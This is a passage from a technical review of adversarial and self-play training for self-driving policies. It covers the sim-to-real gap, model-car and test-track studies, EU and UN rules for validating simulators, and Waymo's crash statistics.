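Marvi and colleagues define the score as the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision. That can't be literally true on nuPlan, where the driver collides in 9.5% of runs but scores 99%, so the two measures must count collisions differently. Judging by the collision columns, the probing cars did not make the driver safer. They did help it reach its goal more often on unfamiliar maps, which is useful but not an adversary's main purpose.

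The same experiment included a simple imitation of GIGAFLOW's randomised rewards, which scored only 94.7% on Waymo. GIGAFLOW itself trained on several hundred times as many transitions, so learning many driving styles at once may only help when training is very long.

### What each method finds and misses

| Method | What it searches for | What keeps the traffic plausible | Failures it tends to miss |
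|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-seeking adversary | Ways to make the driver crash | Limits on movement or a penalty for unusual behaviour | Endless waiting, harmless rule-breaking |
| Ordinary self-play | Nothing in particular | Most cars want to arrive safely | Trouble with drivers who don't share its habits |
| CounterPlay | Better ways through failed runs | The same as in self-play | Failures that none of the five styles can fix |
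| Uncertainty-driven self-play | Situations that confuse the driver | Probing cars also keep their ordinary driving reward | Mistakes the driver makes confidently |

A crash-seeking adversary gets no reward when a car waits at a junction forever, and training against one could make the waiting worse if it makes the driver more cautious. Self-play has the opposite weakness, because the driver trains with copies of itself, which seldom exploit one another. It can therefore drive billions of kilometres without encountering a car that refuses to cooperate.

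Neither approach guarantees realistic traffic. Adversaries built from recordings distort the human behaviour they start from, most of all in the attacking car. Cars trained by self-play have sensible goals but can develop habits that no human driver has. GIGAFLOW's driver, which was trained without human data, scored 0.62 on a benchmark that measures how closely simulated traffic resembles real driving, ahead of several methods that had learned from recordings. But the score is an average over ordinary scenes, so it is weak evidence that the driver behaves as people do just before a crash. Waabi's method, in which the teacher has to solve the scenes it creates, combines elements of both approaches.

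None of these studies compares self-play with a separately trained, crash-seeking adversary at equal compute. The methods compared with CounterPlay all had the same number of additional transitions, and the uncertainty study gave every method the same number of training steps, but neither study included such an adversary. A fair comparison would count the adversary's own training toward its compute budget, as CounterPlay counts rejected retries, and would test both drivers in traffic new to both. Until that comparison is done, the strongest case is for using an adversary as a second stage. Self-play can teach general driving with little compute, and an adversary could then look for the crashes that copies of the driver almost never cause.

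## Tests on physical vehicles

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from simulators. Researchers call the difference between simulated and real driving the reality gap. Because of it, the crashes an adversary finds may not happen to a real car, and a driver that has learned to avoid them may be no safer on a real road. For example, a crash might recur on a test track, but the driver's way of avoiding it might work only in the simulator.

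### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) searched for unsafe situations in simulation and then repeated some of them with a real car. They used laser scans and photographs to build a detailed virtual copy (a "digital twin") of part of GoMentum Station, a test facility in California. Baidu's Apollo software drove both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

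In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. Three numbers define each test case: the delay between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds), the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres), and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds). The search drew these numbers at random for 1,294 simulated runs. It counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres, which happened in 2% of runs.

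For the track tests, Fremont and colleagues chose two unsafe cases, three "marginal" cases that were safe but had settings similar to those of unsafe cases, and two clearly safe cases. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. They repeated each case several times, for 23 runs in total.

| Case, as judged in simulation | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
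|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.2 m | 2.1 to 6.2 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 1.9 m | 1.6 to 3.2 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.1 m | 7.2 to 7.9 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.8 m | 3.4 to 14.4 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.9 m | 1.9 to 6.4 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.5 m | 2.8 to 8.5 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 6.0 m | 6.4 to 9.0 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in one of those five. Fourteen of the 15 runs of marginal and safe cases (93.3%) were safe. If the 23 runs were independent, chance alone would produce an association this strong less than 1% of the time. They weren't quite independent, because they repeated only seven cases, but the simulator was clearly useful for choosing what to test.

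Both unsafe cases caused trouble on the track at least twice, so each exposed a real weakness, though not on every attempt. The 62.5% therefore doesn't mean that three in eight simulated failures were false. Distances in simulation were a poor guide to distances on the track. The third marginal case looked safer in simulation than the first safe one, but the real car came within 1.9 metres of the dummy. Similarity to known failures was a better warning here than simulated distance.

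Fremont and colleagues also looked for the causes of the six unsafe track runs. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, its planner alternated between yielding and going first. They diagnosed these failures from the track data, so the simulated car may have failed for different reasons.

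Some of the differences arose because the experimenters had to start the dummy by hand, using a countdown. To remove this error, they simulated four track runs five more times each, using the timings achieved on the track. The simulated car's path still differed from the real one by 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope imprecisely.

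The simulator was deterministic, so the differences between repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. This weakens the argument that a single safe run proves a scenario solvable, because that argument holds only if the whole system is deterministic.

### Seeing and steering

The car's sensors and its motion can both differ from the simulation. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, separated these effects with a small model car on indoor tracks. They compared four kinds of test:

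- **Simulation**, in which both the car and its sensor data are virtual.
- **Vehicle-in-the-loop**, in which the real car moves but its driving software receives simulated sensor data.
- **Mixed reality**, in which the real car uses its own sensors and the computer inserts virtual objects into their data.
- **Real driving**, with real obstacles.

They tested two drivers. The end-to-end driver was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed commands, and had learned by imitation from real images. The modular driver found obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and then followed it. Neither failed on an easy course in any kind of test. On two other courses, the numbers of runs that ended in a collision or off the road were:

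| Driver and course | Real driving | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

In simulation, the end-to-end driver did very badly on the bend, where the real car never failed, and flawlessly in the unfamiliar room, where the real car always failed. Because these errors went in opposite directions, no single correction factor could fix both.

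The vehicle-in-the-loop results suggest that perception was the main problem. In simulation, the car travelled 30% too far at a given throttle setting, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Using the real car removed almost all of this error, but the end-to-end driver still failed every run on the bend. Using real sensor data with virtual objects added made the failure counts similar to those in real driving.

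Lambertenghi and colleagues were able to test this directly on the modular driver by bypassing its perception and giving the planner the obstacles' true positions. The real car's failures on the bend then fell from four in eight to none, and the simulated and real results agreed. Motion errors may matter more outdoors, because the obstacles in these tests stood still and a model car indoors has far less momentum than a full-size car on a wet road.

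Most of the co-trained and self-play drivers described earlier receive the exact positions of other vehicles, as did the full-size car in Feng and colleagues' augmented-reality track tests. A test that supplies exact positions would have missed all four of the model car's failures on the bend, because in the ablation none of them happened when the planner received the obstacles' positions.

### What researchers usually measure

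Studies still rarely compare pass and fail results. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the reality gap and 76 used a full-size vehicle. The most common measurements, used in 107 studies, compared sensor data or perception results. Only 34 studies reported safety outcomes such as collisions, not all of them from real vehicles.

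Such measurements can fail to show how much a simulator's errors affect test results. A more realistic image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error may turn a near miss into a crash. The survey therefore distinguishes false confidence, where a car passes in simulation but fails in reality, from false alarms, where it fails only in simulation. It calls for benchmarks that report both, separately for routine situations and for those where the car is close to the threshold between passing and failing.

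A single agreement rate would hide this distinction. In the GoMentum tests, simulation and track agreed in 19 of 23 runs (83%). Predicting that every run would be safe would have been correct in 17 runs (74%) but would have missed all six failures.

### How an adversary finds the simulator's mistakes

The GoMentum search sampled at random, so it did not systematically favour situations in which the simulator was wrong. A learned adversary can come to favour them, because it earns the same reward whether a crash comes from a fault in the driving software or in the simulator.

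In a hypothetical simulator, random sampling produces 125 crashes per million runs. In 100 of them the driver is at fault, and a real car would crash too. The other 25 are false, perhaps because the simulated LiDAR fails to detect a dark lorry at an angle where a real sensor would. An adversary then makes the real crashes 1,000 times more frequent and the false ones 10,000 times more frequent, because moving a lorry to the right angle is easier than creating a real emergency.

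| Crashes per million runs | Real failures | False crashes | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| Adversarial search | 100,000 | 250,000 | 71% |
| Random sampling, after the driver fixes 90% of its real faults | 10 | 25 | 71% |
| Adversarial search, after the same improvement | 10,000 | 250,000 | 96% |

In general, if a share $f$ of crashes is false under random sampling, and the search favours simulator errors $k$ times as strongly as real faults, the false share becomes

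$$\frac{fk}{fk+1-f}.$$

With $k=1$, the search leaves the share unchanged. The value used here, $k=10$, is invented, and none of the studies described here measures $k$ for a learned adversary. The last two rows don't depend on $k$ being large, though. As a driver improves, its own faults become rarer while the simulator's faults remain, unless the driver learns to work around those too.

There is some evidence for this even without an adversary. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a very capable driver through self-play, and faults in the simulated scenes caused most of its collisions in the Waymo scenarios. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* argues that if one simulated traffic scenario in ten contains unintended behaviour, sorting real failures from artefacts becomes time-consuming.

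The hypothetical search is still a good way to find faults. It needs about 290 runs to produce 100 crashes, 29 of them real, while random sampling would need 800,000 runs to produce 100. An engineer who can recognise a false crash by watching a replay should prefer the search. But in co-training, nobody inspects each crash before the driver learns from it, so in this example the driver would learn mostly from the simulator's mistakes.

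Penalising unlikely manoeuvres may not remove the false crashes. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable crash, and an ordinary lane change that triggers a sensor glitch is more probable than a reckless one that causes a real emergency. Solvability filters and regret-based rewards help only if no driver could survive the glitch. If a driver can survive by never letting a lorry reach the angle that triggers it, the scenario passes the filter and the driver being trained learns a pointless habit. Importance sampling restores the natural proportions, which brings the share of false crashes back to 20%, but the estimated crash rate is still 125 per million instead of 100.

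The driver can exploit the simulator too. Sisask and colleagues' driver avoided the penalty at a red light by going around the stop line, which exploited a gap in the simulator's rules. A driver can also exploit errors in the simulated physics, for example by braking later than a real road would allow. An adversary has trouble exposing such habits because they work in the simulator. It also can't provoke a sensor error that the simulated sensor never makes. A simulator that is too forgiving therefore gives false confidence, however hard the adversary searches.

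### Adversarial training on real hardware

Few physical tests of adversarially trained drivers exist, and the clearest one used model cars. The co-training experiments described earlier tested their drivers in simulation. Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, attribute the general preference for simulation to its low cost and lack of physical risk. They instead attack models that predict trajectories from recorded traffic at real junctions, which doesn't require a moving car either.

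*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) examines whether safety gains carry over to rare real-world events, but all of its experiments run in the MetaDrive simulator, in scenarios converted from recordings. Hu and colleagues ran field tests with a small ground robot, which had to pass through a narrow gap, go around a barrier and avoid a moving obstacle. But they trained their driver against adversarial traffic in a separate experiment with different inputs and tasks, so the robot tests don't show whether that training transfers.

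*Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer* (Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues, 2019) reports a test with model cars in a 1:25-scale town at the University of Delaware. "Zero-shot" means that the driving policy receives no further training after simulation. Two groups of cars approached a roundabout from different directions. The learned policy controlled the leading car in each group, and the others followed a standard formula for human driving. The policy was trained mainly to reduce delay, for example by slowing one group so that the other could pass without stopping.

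During training, an adversary could slightly change the policy's two accelerations, 20 of the numbers the policy observed, or both. The adversary and the policy played a zero-sum game, as in Pinto and colleagues' method. Other policies trained with random noise instead, and one trained with no disturbance. On the model roads, the researchers varied the sizes of the groups and when they set off.

| How the policy trained | Trials | Average travel time | Crashes |
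|---|---|---|---|
| No learned policy (all cars follow the formula) | 47 | 23.6 s | 0 |
| No disturbance | 32 | 22.8 s | 0 |
| Random noise in actions | 37 | 23.1 s | 0 |
| Random noise in observations | 18 | 23.0 s | 0 |
| Random noise in both | 26 | 25.8 s | 0 |
| Adversary changes actions | 23 | 22.1 s | 0 |
| Adversary changes observations | 26 | 21.4 s | 10 |
| Adversary changes both | 29 | 22.1 s | 0 |

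All three adversarially trained policies were faster than the others, but the fastest had 10 crashes in 26 trials. It accelerated hard, and the two cars it controlled collided with each other. The policies' reward penalized stopping, jerky driving and speeding, but not collisions. Training against an adversary that tries to lower this reward therefore mainly makes the policy better at keeping traffic moving. The result shows the importance of choosing the right reward, but provides little evidence about adversaries that try to cause crashes.

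Even the advantage in travel time is uncertain. Chalaki and colleagues deployed one policy per training method, so a lucky training run could account for a difference of less than a second. The comparison with random noise was also uneven. The noise added to actions had a standard deviation of 0.5, while the adversary could change them by at most 0.1, so the policies trained with noise faced much larger disturbances and may have become more cautious.

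### Other simulation-trained drivers in real cars

Xiaomi EV has put driving systems trained with self-play in full-size cars, but the company compared training with and without self-play on a simulated benchmark, so the comparison doesn't show that self-play made the real cars safer. Sisask and colleagues still regard their Tartu driver as a step towards deployment. They list scale, reward design and the limited view from a real car as the main challenges.

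Self-play takes little computing because the simulator gives the driver a list of positions and speeds. A real car has to work these out from its sensors' limited view. According to *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), this has largely confined self-play to traffic simulation. In their method, a driver first learns by self-play from exact positions, over 2.4 billion simulated kilometres. The researchers then freeze the part of its network that chooses actions and train a second network to supply that part with information from camera images. They know the true positions of the surrounding vehicles for each of 1.83 million recorded images, so they can train the camera version to choose the same action as the original.

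Xiong and colleagues tested the trained driving model in 88 scenarios with photorealistic images, where it matched or beat earlier camera-based models. Its vision system was trained on real photographs, which should narrow the perception gap, but no test has yet shown that the model can drive a real car.

Some policies trained without an adversary or self-play have gone straight from simulation to driving real cars. *MILER* (2026) describes a policy for rough terrain that trained on a billion simulated samples in about 68 hours. It then drove two different vehicles, one on a dry day and the other on a rainy evening. Each completed a 3-kilometre track three times without human intervention, passing hairpin bends, tall grass, poles and construction barriers. The transfer to a second vehicle in different weather is encouraging, but 18 kilometres without an intervention is only enough to show,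 with 95% confidence, that the policy requires an intervention less than once every 6 kilometres on average on that track. The listed obstacles also don't include other traffic.

*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) presents a method for moving a policy trained in the CARLA simulator to a full-size car, and describes such deployments as very limited. Earlier work often dealt with special tasks such as parking or drifting, or needed further training in the real world. Similarly, only nine of the 235 studies in the survey of the reality gap address the transfer of driving policies, though the survey's search focused on testing and probably missed some papers about training.

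### Ways to narrow the gap

Domain randomisation changes the simulator at random during training, so that the real world may look like one more variation. In the earlier braking example, the simulator assumed a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared but the wet road allowed only 5, so the car needed 22.5 metres to stop instead of 14. If training varies the deceleration between 4 and 9, and the driver can't tell which value applies, it has to leave 28 metres to be safe every time. That gap is long enough for the wet road but twice what the dry road requires. A range of 6 to 9 would teach the driver to leave only 19 metres, and it would still crash on the wet road.

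The Delaware group's results with randomisation are mixed. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) reports that adding noise to both observations and actions let a policy transfer to the model cars. In the later experiment by Chalaki and colleagues, a policy trained this way took 9% longer than cars with no learned policy, and training with any of the three kinds of random noise gave worse results than training with none. An adversary could concentrate on the variations the driver handles worst, but it can also choose extreme ones that never occur, so the designer still has to set a sensible range.

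Calibration uses measurements from real vehicles to set that range, or to correct the simulator directly. It works only under conditions that the measurements cover. In the indoor study, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres too small in left turns but only 0.16 metres in right turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulator's settings came mainly from right turns. An adversary makes this problem worse because it forces hard braking and sudden swerves, which are probably rare in data from ordinary driving.

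Learned sensor simulation addresses perception by using a neural network trained on recordings to generate the images the car would see, including after it leaves the recorded path. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) compared three ways of training a steering policy for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The first policy learned only from fixed recordings, the second trained in a simulator that shifts recorded images to show the view from a slightly different position, and the third trained in a learned simulator, or world model. The first policy came closest to human trajectories on recorded data, with an average error of 0.361 compared with 0.369 and 0.394, but it failed when its own steering determined what it saw next.

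The two policies trained in simulators gave useful assistance in users' cars, judged by the share of time and distance that drivers kept the system on. This is good evidence that a learned simulator can train a policy that works on real roads, but much weaker evidence about emergencies, because a human was supervising the system and switching it off was a normal part of using it. The 2026 survey also cautions that a learned simulator may match its recordings but be inaccurate once the car departs from them, which is where an adversary tends to push the car.

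Mixed-reality testing has the most direct evidence of reproducing real failures, though that evidence comes only from a model car. It could be used to recheck crashes found in simulation, because real sensors would rule out many of the false ones without putting a real obstacle in the vehicle's path. But the inserted objects are still synthetic, so this check could miss a fault in how the computer draws a pedestrian.

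The last resort is to replay the crashes on a track with physical dummies. At GoMentum, about eight people took half a day to set up and another half a day to do around 25 runs. At that pace, running 1,000 of an adversary's crashes once each would take 40 days, but a random sample would be enough to estimate what share are false. If 18 out of 25 crashes failed to recur, the estimate would be 72%, plus or minus about 18 percentage points. Each crash would need several runs, though, because one of the real weaknesses at GoMentum appeared in only two of its four runs.

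## Company practice, regulation and road records

Repeating every simulated crash on a track would take too long, so companies have to decide how far to trust their simulators, and regulators have to decide how much weight to give simulation results as evidence. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) held interviews of about an hour with nine people who develop or test driving systems, each at a different company. They worked in Belgium, China, Germany, Japan, Sweden and the UK, in jobs ranging from system tester to managing director. The researchers found seven of them through their own contacts, and none was based in the United States, where Waymo is based. The interviews therefore show how some practitioners work, but not how common each practice is.

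### How companies choose and run their tests

The interviewees take scenarios from regulations and standards, expert knowledge, recorded drives and programs that generate new ones. The choice depends on the function under test, since automated parking and motorway driving need different situations and pass criteria. A tester at a large Chinese carmaker described continually adding scenarios, both generated and drawn from road data, and sorting them by surroundings and driving conditions.

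Nearly all interviewees described testing at several levels. Engineers run the software alone in a simulator, then add the car's real computers and other hardware, and eventually test the whole vehicle on a track and on public roads. They don't always follow this order, and often go back to the simulator when the software changes. They prefer simulation where it is good enough, because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

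The interviewees considered that a simulator may be adequate for testing planning and control but unsuitable for testing perception. Testing a planner requires roughly the right positions and speeds, while testing perception also requires realistic lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour, which are expensive or difficult to reproduce faithfully. This fits the model-car tests, where perception caused most of the disagreement between simulated and real driving. Most co-training experiments avoid this problem because their drivers receive exact positions, but they therefore cover only the part of the software for which simulation is most reliable.

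A senior engineer in the UK said that engineers compress a trained network so that it runs fast enough on the car's computer, and that the compressed version may behave differently. Companies therefore test it again in simulation. A co-trained driver learns to survive the adversary before compression, so an adversary that attacked the compressed version might find crashes that the original would have avoided.

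The interviewees also had doubts about generated scenarios. An engineering manager warned that critical scenarios made by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic, and a chief engineer pointed out that realism is hard to judge in camera images and LiDAR data. None of the nine had an established method for deciding when a set of scenarios is realistic or complete enough. Without such a method, a company has to set the limits on an adversary largely by judgement.

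Deciding when to stop testing involves judgement too. Companies use coverage measures, pass rates and mileage targets, and one releases its software in stages, with a target for each. Two interviewees said they rely partly on experience when these measures are inconclusive, and two said that time and resources can limit how much they test. A system analyst who builds formal safety arguments still found it difficult to define "safe enough".

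### What companies disclose about rare events

The interviews were about testing, so they don't show whether any of these companies trains its driver against an adversary. Companies' own publications give more detail on how they create rare events, but little on training against an adversary.

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, a neural network that generates the camera and LiDAR data a car would record while driving through an artificial scene. Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large collection of videos. Engineers then trained it further to produce LiDAR data as well as images. Because Genie's training data extended far beyond Waymo's own recordings, the World Model can depict things the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant,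 and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

- **Driving actions.** They can make the ego vehicle take a different path from the one in a recording and see what follows.
- **Layout.** They can move other road users, change how they behave, and alter roads and traffic signals.
- **Language.** They can describe a change in words, such as fog or nightfall, or ask for a completely new scene.

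The first of these controls helps detect overcaution, which a crash-seeking adversary would not test for. Waymo gives the example of a recorded drive in which its car yielded, and engineers want to know whether it could safely have driven more assertively.

People seem to choose the rare events in all of Waymo's examples, and its announcement doesn't mention a learned adversary. In principle, an adversary could use the same controls, choosing where a motorcyclist appears or how thick the fog is, and earn a reward when the car fails. Waymo may already do this, or it may have found the idea unhelpful. The announcement also gives no figures for how closely the generated sensor data match real data. This would be particularly hard to check for rare events, because Waymo presumably has few LiDAR recordings of elephants or tornadoes.

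NVIDIA, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, says its world model, OmniDreams, has a similar purpose. OmniDreams can show what the cameras would have seen if the recorded car had turned right instead of going straight, and NVIDIA expects such variations to cover more rare events.

The research from Waabi, Xiaomi EV and Torc comes closer to adversarial training, but none of these publications describes a vehicle on public roads whose driving software trained against a learned, crash-seeking adversary. Waabi tested its driving software in simulation, Xiaomi EV used self-play without a crash-seeking adversary, and Torc's planner faced an adversary only in testing. A research paper also doesn't establish how a company trains the software in its vehicles.

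Outsiders can't infer much from this silence. The managing director whom Song and colleagues interviewed in Japan said that developers rarely share comparable results, sensor set-ups or test procedures. Companies have commercial reasons to keep a successful training method secret, and little reason to disclose a method they tried and abandoned.

### The EU's rules for validating a simulator

A regulator can require a company to show its evidence even if the company never publishes it. The EU already has detailed requirements for simulation in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that wants to use simulation results has to document, among other things, that it has done the following:

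1. Stated what the simulation is for, listed its assumptions and limitations, and justified how much disagreement with reality is acceptable for that purpose.
2. Checked the code, and explored the inputs widely enough to find combinations that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic.
3. Changed the inputs slightly to see which of them affect the results most, and calibrated those with robust methods.
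4. Compared the simulation with real measurements, such as how often the sensors detect an object, where the car is at each moment, or when it starts to brake.
5. Estimated how errors in the data, the settings and the structure of the model affect the results, and added safety margins where necessary.

The approval authority examines this documentation and may run its own physical tests. The outcome determines the conditions under which the manufacturer may rely on the simulator.

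The braking example from earlier sections illustrates the last step. The simulator assumes a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 14 of the 20 metres available. If repeated measurements put the true figure between 7 and 9, the stopping distance is between 12.5 and 16.1 metres. The manufacturer should count the car as safe only if the gap is more than 16.1 metres, so with 20 metres it still passes. But if all the measurements came from dry roads, the margin won't cover a wet road on which the car needs 22.5 metres. Under the regulation, manufacturers are to separate random variation from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The wet road belongs to the second kind, and a manufacturer can add a margin for it only after realising that the measurements omit wet roads.

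An adversary could help with the search for unrealistic behaviour in step 2. False crashes hinder training, but each one shows a combination of inputs for which the simulator can't be trusted. Engineers can therefore sort an adversary's crashes into real and false ones to get evidence about both the driver and the simulator.

The regulation also requires that the scenarios a manufacturer uses to validate the simulator be sufficient for the simulator to perform the same way in other scenarios. This might be reasonable if the new scenarios resemble the old ones, but an adversary makes the standard harder to meet because it searches for unusual ones.

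However, the regulation sets no figure for how closely simulation and reality must agree. The manufacturer proposes the measures and the threshold, and has to justify them. The manufacturer also does not have to compare whether the car crashes in simulation with whether it crashes in reality, although these outcomes matter most. Judging by the car's path, a manufacturer might well have called the GoMentum simulator accurate, even though it poorly predicted how close the real car came to the dummy. Requiring manufacturers to report both false alarms and false confidence would reveal such disagreements more directly.

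Besides simulation, the EU rules require physical tests of situations an adversary typically exploits. In these tests, a car ahead brakes at 6 metres per second squared or harder until it stops, and other vehicles cut in at various distances and speeds, including cases where a collision is unavoidable. To pass a test for overcaution, the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch. A driving policy that had learned from an adversary to brake for anything unexpected could fail this test.

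Since 2022, the EU has allowed driverless vehicles onto its market through exemptions from certain rules, but only up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted in March, the European Commission concluded that it could start lifting this limit for automated valet parking, in which vehicles park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The amendment adds detailed parking tests but does not change the requirements for validating simulators.

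### The UN regulation, the UK and the United States

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards adopted its first international rules for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules come in two versions with the same technical basis. One is a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, a non-binding template for a group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada.

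The binding version is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the binding version will become UN Regulation No. 185 at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier expected date, about a month after adoption.

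Under both versions, manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The evidence can come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Authorities check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover the conditions it could reasonably foresee, rather than relying on a fixed list of tests. This should give companies a reason to use learned adversaries, which can find foreseeable dangers that nobody on the team had thought of. But a company might dismiss an inconvenient crash as too strange to be reasonably foreseeable, and an assessor would find that hard to dispute without an accepted measure of realism.

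The simulation requirements resemble the EU's. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft template, emphasises that authorities must be able to understand a simulator's limitations and may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Under an April proposal from the European Commission, also listed there, assessors could choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests by starting from the system's design and the claims in the safety case, and could run the tests in simulation if the tools are suitable.

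An assessor could use an adversary for this purpose, because the adversary needs no access to the software's internals. But tests run on the manufacturer's own simulator share its faults. An assessor who wants an independent check needs at least some tests on a track, and could choose them from the crashes and near misses the adversary generates.

The UK supports the UN rules, according to UN News. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly aims for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves technical requirements, including any for simulation, to more detailed rules.

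The United States has gone less far, with no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, the national road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for comments on the UN template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Participating countries are expected to start the process of adopting some or all of the template, or to explain in writing why they can't. In July, NHTSA announced in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) that it had begun work on its own performance requirements. Meanwhile, it can exempt driverless vehicles from existing standards and change the conditions of those exemptions as the vehicles' software develops.

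In its plans, NHTSA favours tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the federal rulemaking agenda on the Office of Management and Budget's website. An adversary that adapts to each driver doesn't easily meet the repeatability standard, because two companies would face different tests. The agency could instead test every car on a fixed set of the adversary's scenarios. The AdvSim experiments suggest that this would be much easier for some systems than for others, since attacks designed against one driver often failed against another. It might be fairer to fix the adversary's training procedure and computing budget, then store the resulting scenarios so that anyone can repeat a particular test.

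### Waymo's crash record

The most direct evidence of safety comes from cars already on the road. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a non-profit research organisation funded by American car insurers.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because companies must report even minor incidents to the federal government, while the figures for human drivers come from police records. To make them comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of driverless vehicles' incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Across all companies' highly automated vehicles, 22% of incidents definitely or possibly met this test. The researchers then divided the number of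 Waymo's driverless crashes by the distance its cars had driven.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Waymo car hits the vehicle ahead | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits the Waymo car from behind | 40% lower |

The overall result depends on how the researchers classified the incidents, but a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it. If the 22% also applied to Waymo's driverless cars, the researchers would have had to classify about 69% of incidents as reportable for Waymo's rate to equal the human one. Police records probably understate the human rate, because people don't report every crash they should, and this would make the gap look smaller than it is.

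The rear-end figures are relevant to overcaution, which some adversarially trained drivers showed in simulation. A car that often braked for no reason would probably be hit from behind more often than a human-driven car, and Waymo's cars were hit less often. But the reduction was smaller than for crashes overall, so being hit from behind accounts for nearly twice as large a share of Waymo's crashes as of human drivers' ($0.60/0.32\approx1.9$). This may be only because drivers have less control over being hit from behind than over hitting someone else, but it is also consistent with some unnecessary braking.

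None of this shows which part of Waymo's system accounts for its safety record. Its cars differ from human-driven ones in their sensors, maps, reaction times and maintenance, and they have no driver who might be drunk or looking at a phone. Even if Waymo disclosed that it trained against an adversary, a comparison with human drivers couldn't separate the adversary's contribution from the effects of these other differences.

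To do that, the company would have to run two versions of its software on similar roads, one trained with the adversary and one without. Let $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ be their crash rates per million miles. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, each version has to drive about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

million miles. The American rate that Kalra and Paddock used was 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, and a rate 68% lower is about 0.61. If the adversary prevented a fifth of the remaining crashes, each version would need about 580 million miles. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million miles by February 2026 and 271 million by September, or about 10 million a month. At that pace the experiment would take almost ten years, and the software would be obsolete long before the end. If the adversary halved the crash rate,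 about 77 million miles with each version would be enough, which would take 15 months or so. Road records could therefore confirm a very large benefit but would miss a moderate one.

In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some types of crash that rarely led to an investigation. Most crashes remain reportable, but a fall in the raw number of reports after that date could partly reflect the rule change. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

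### Injuries without a crash

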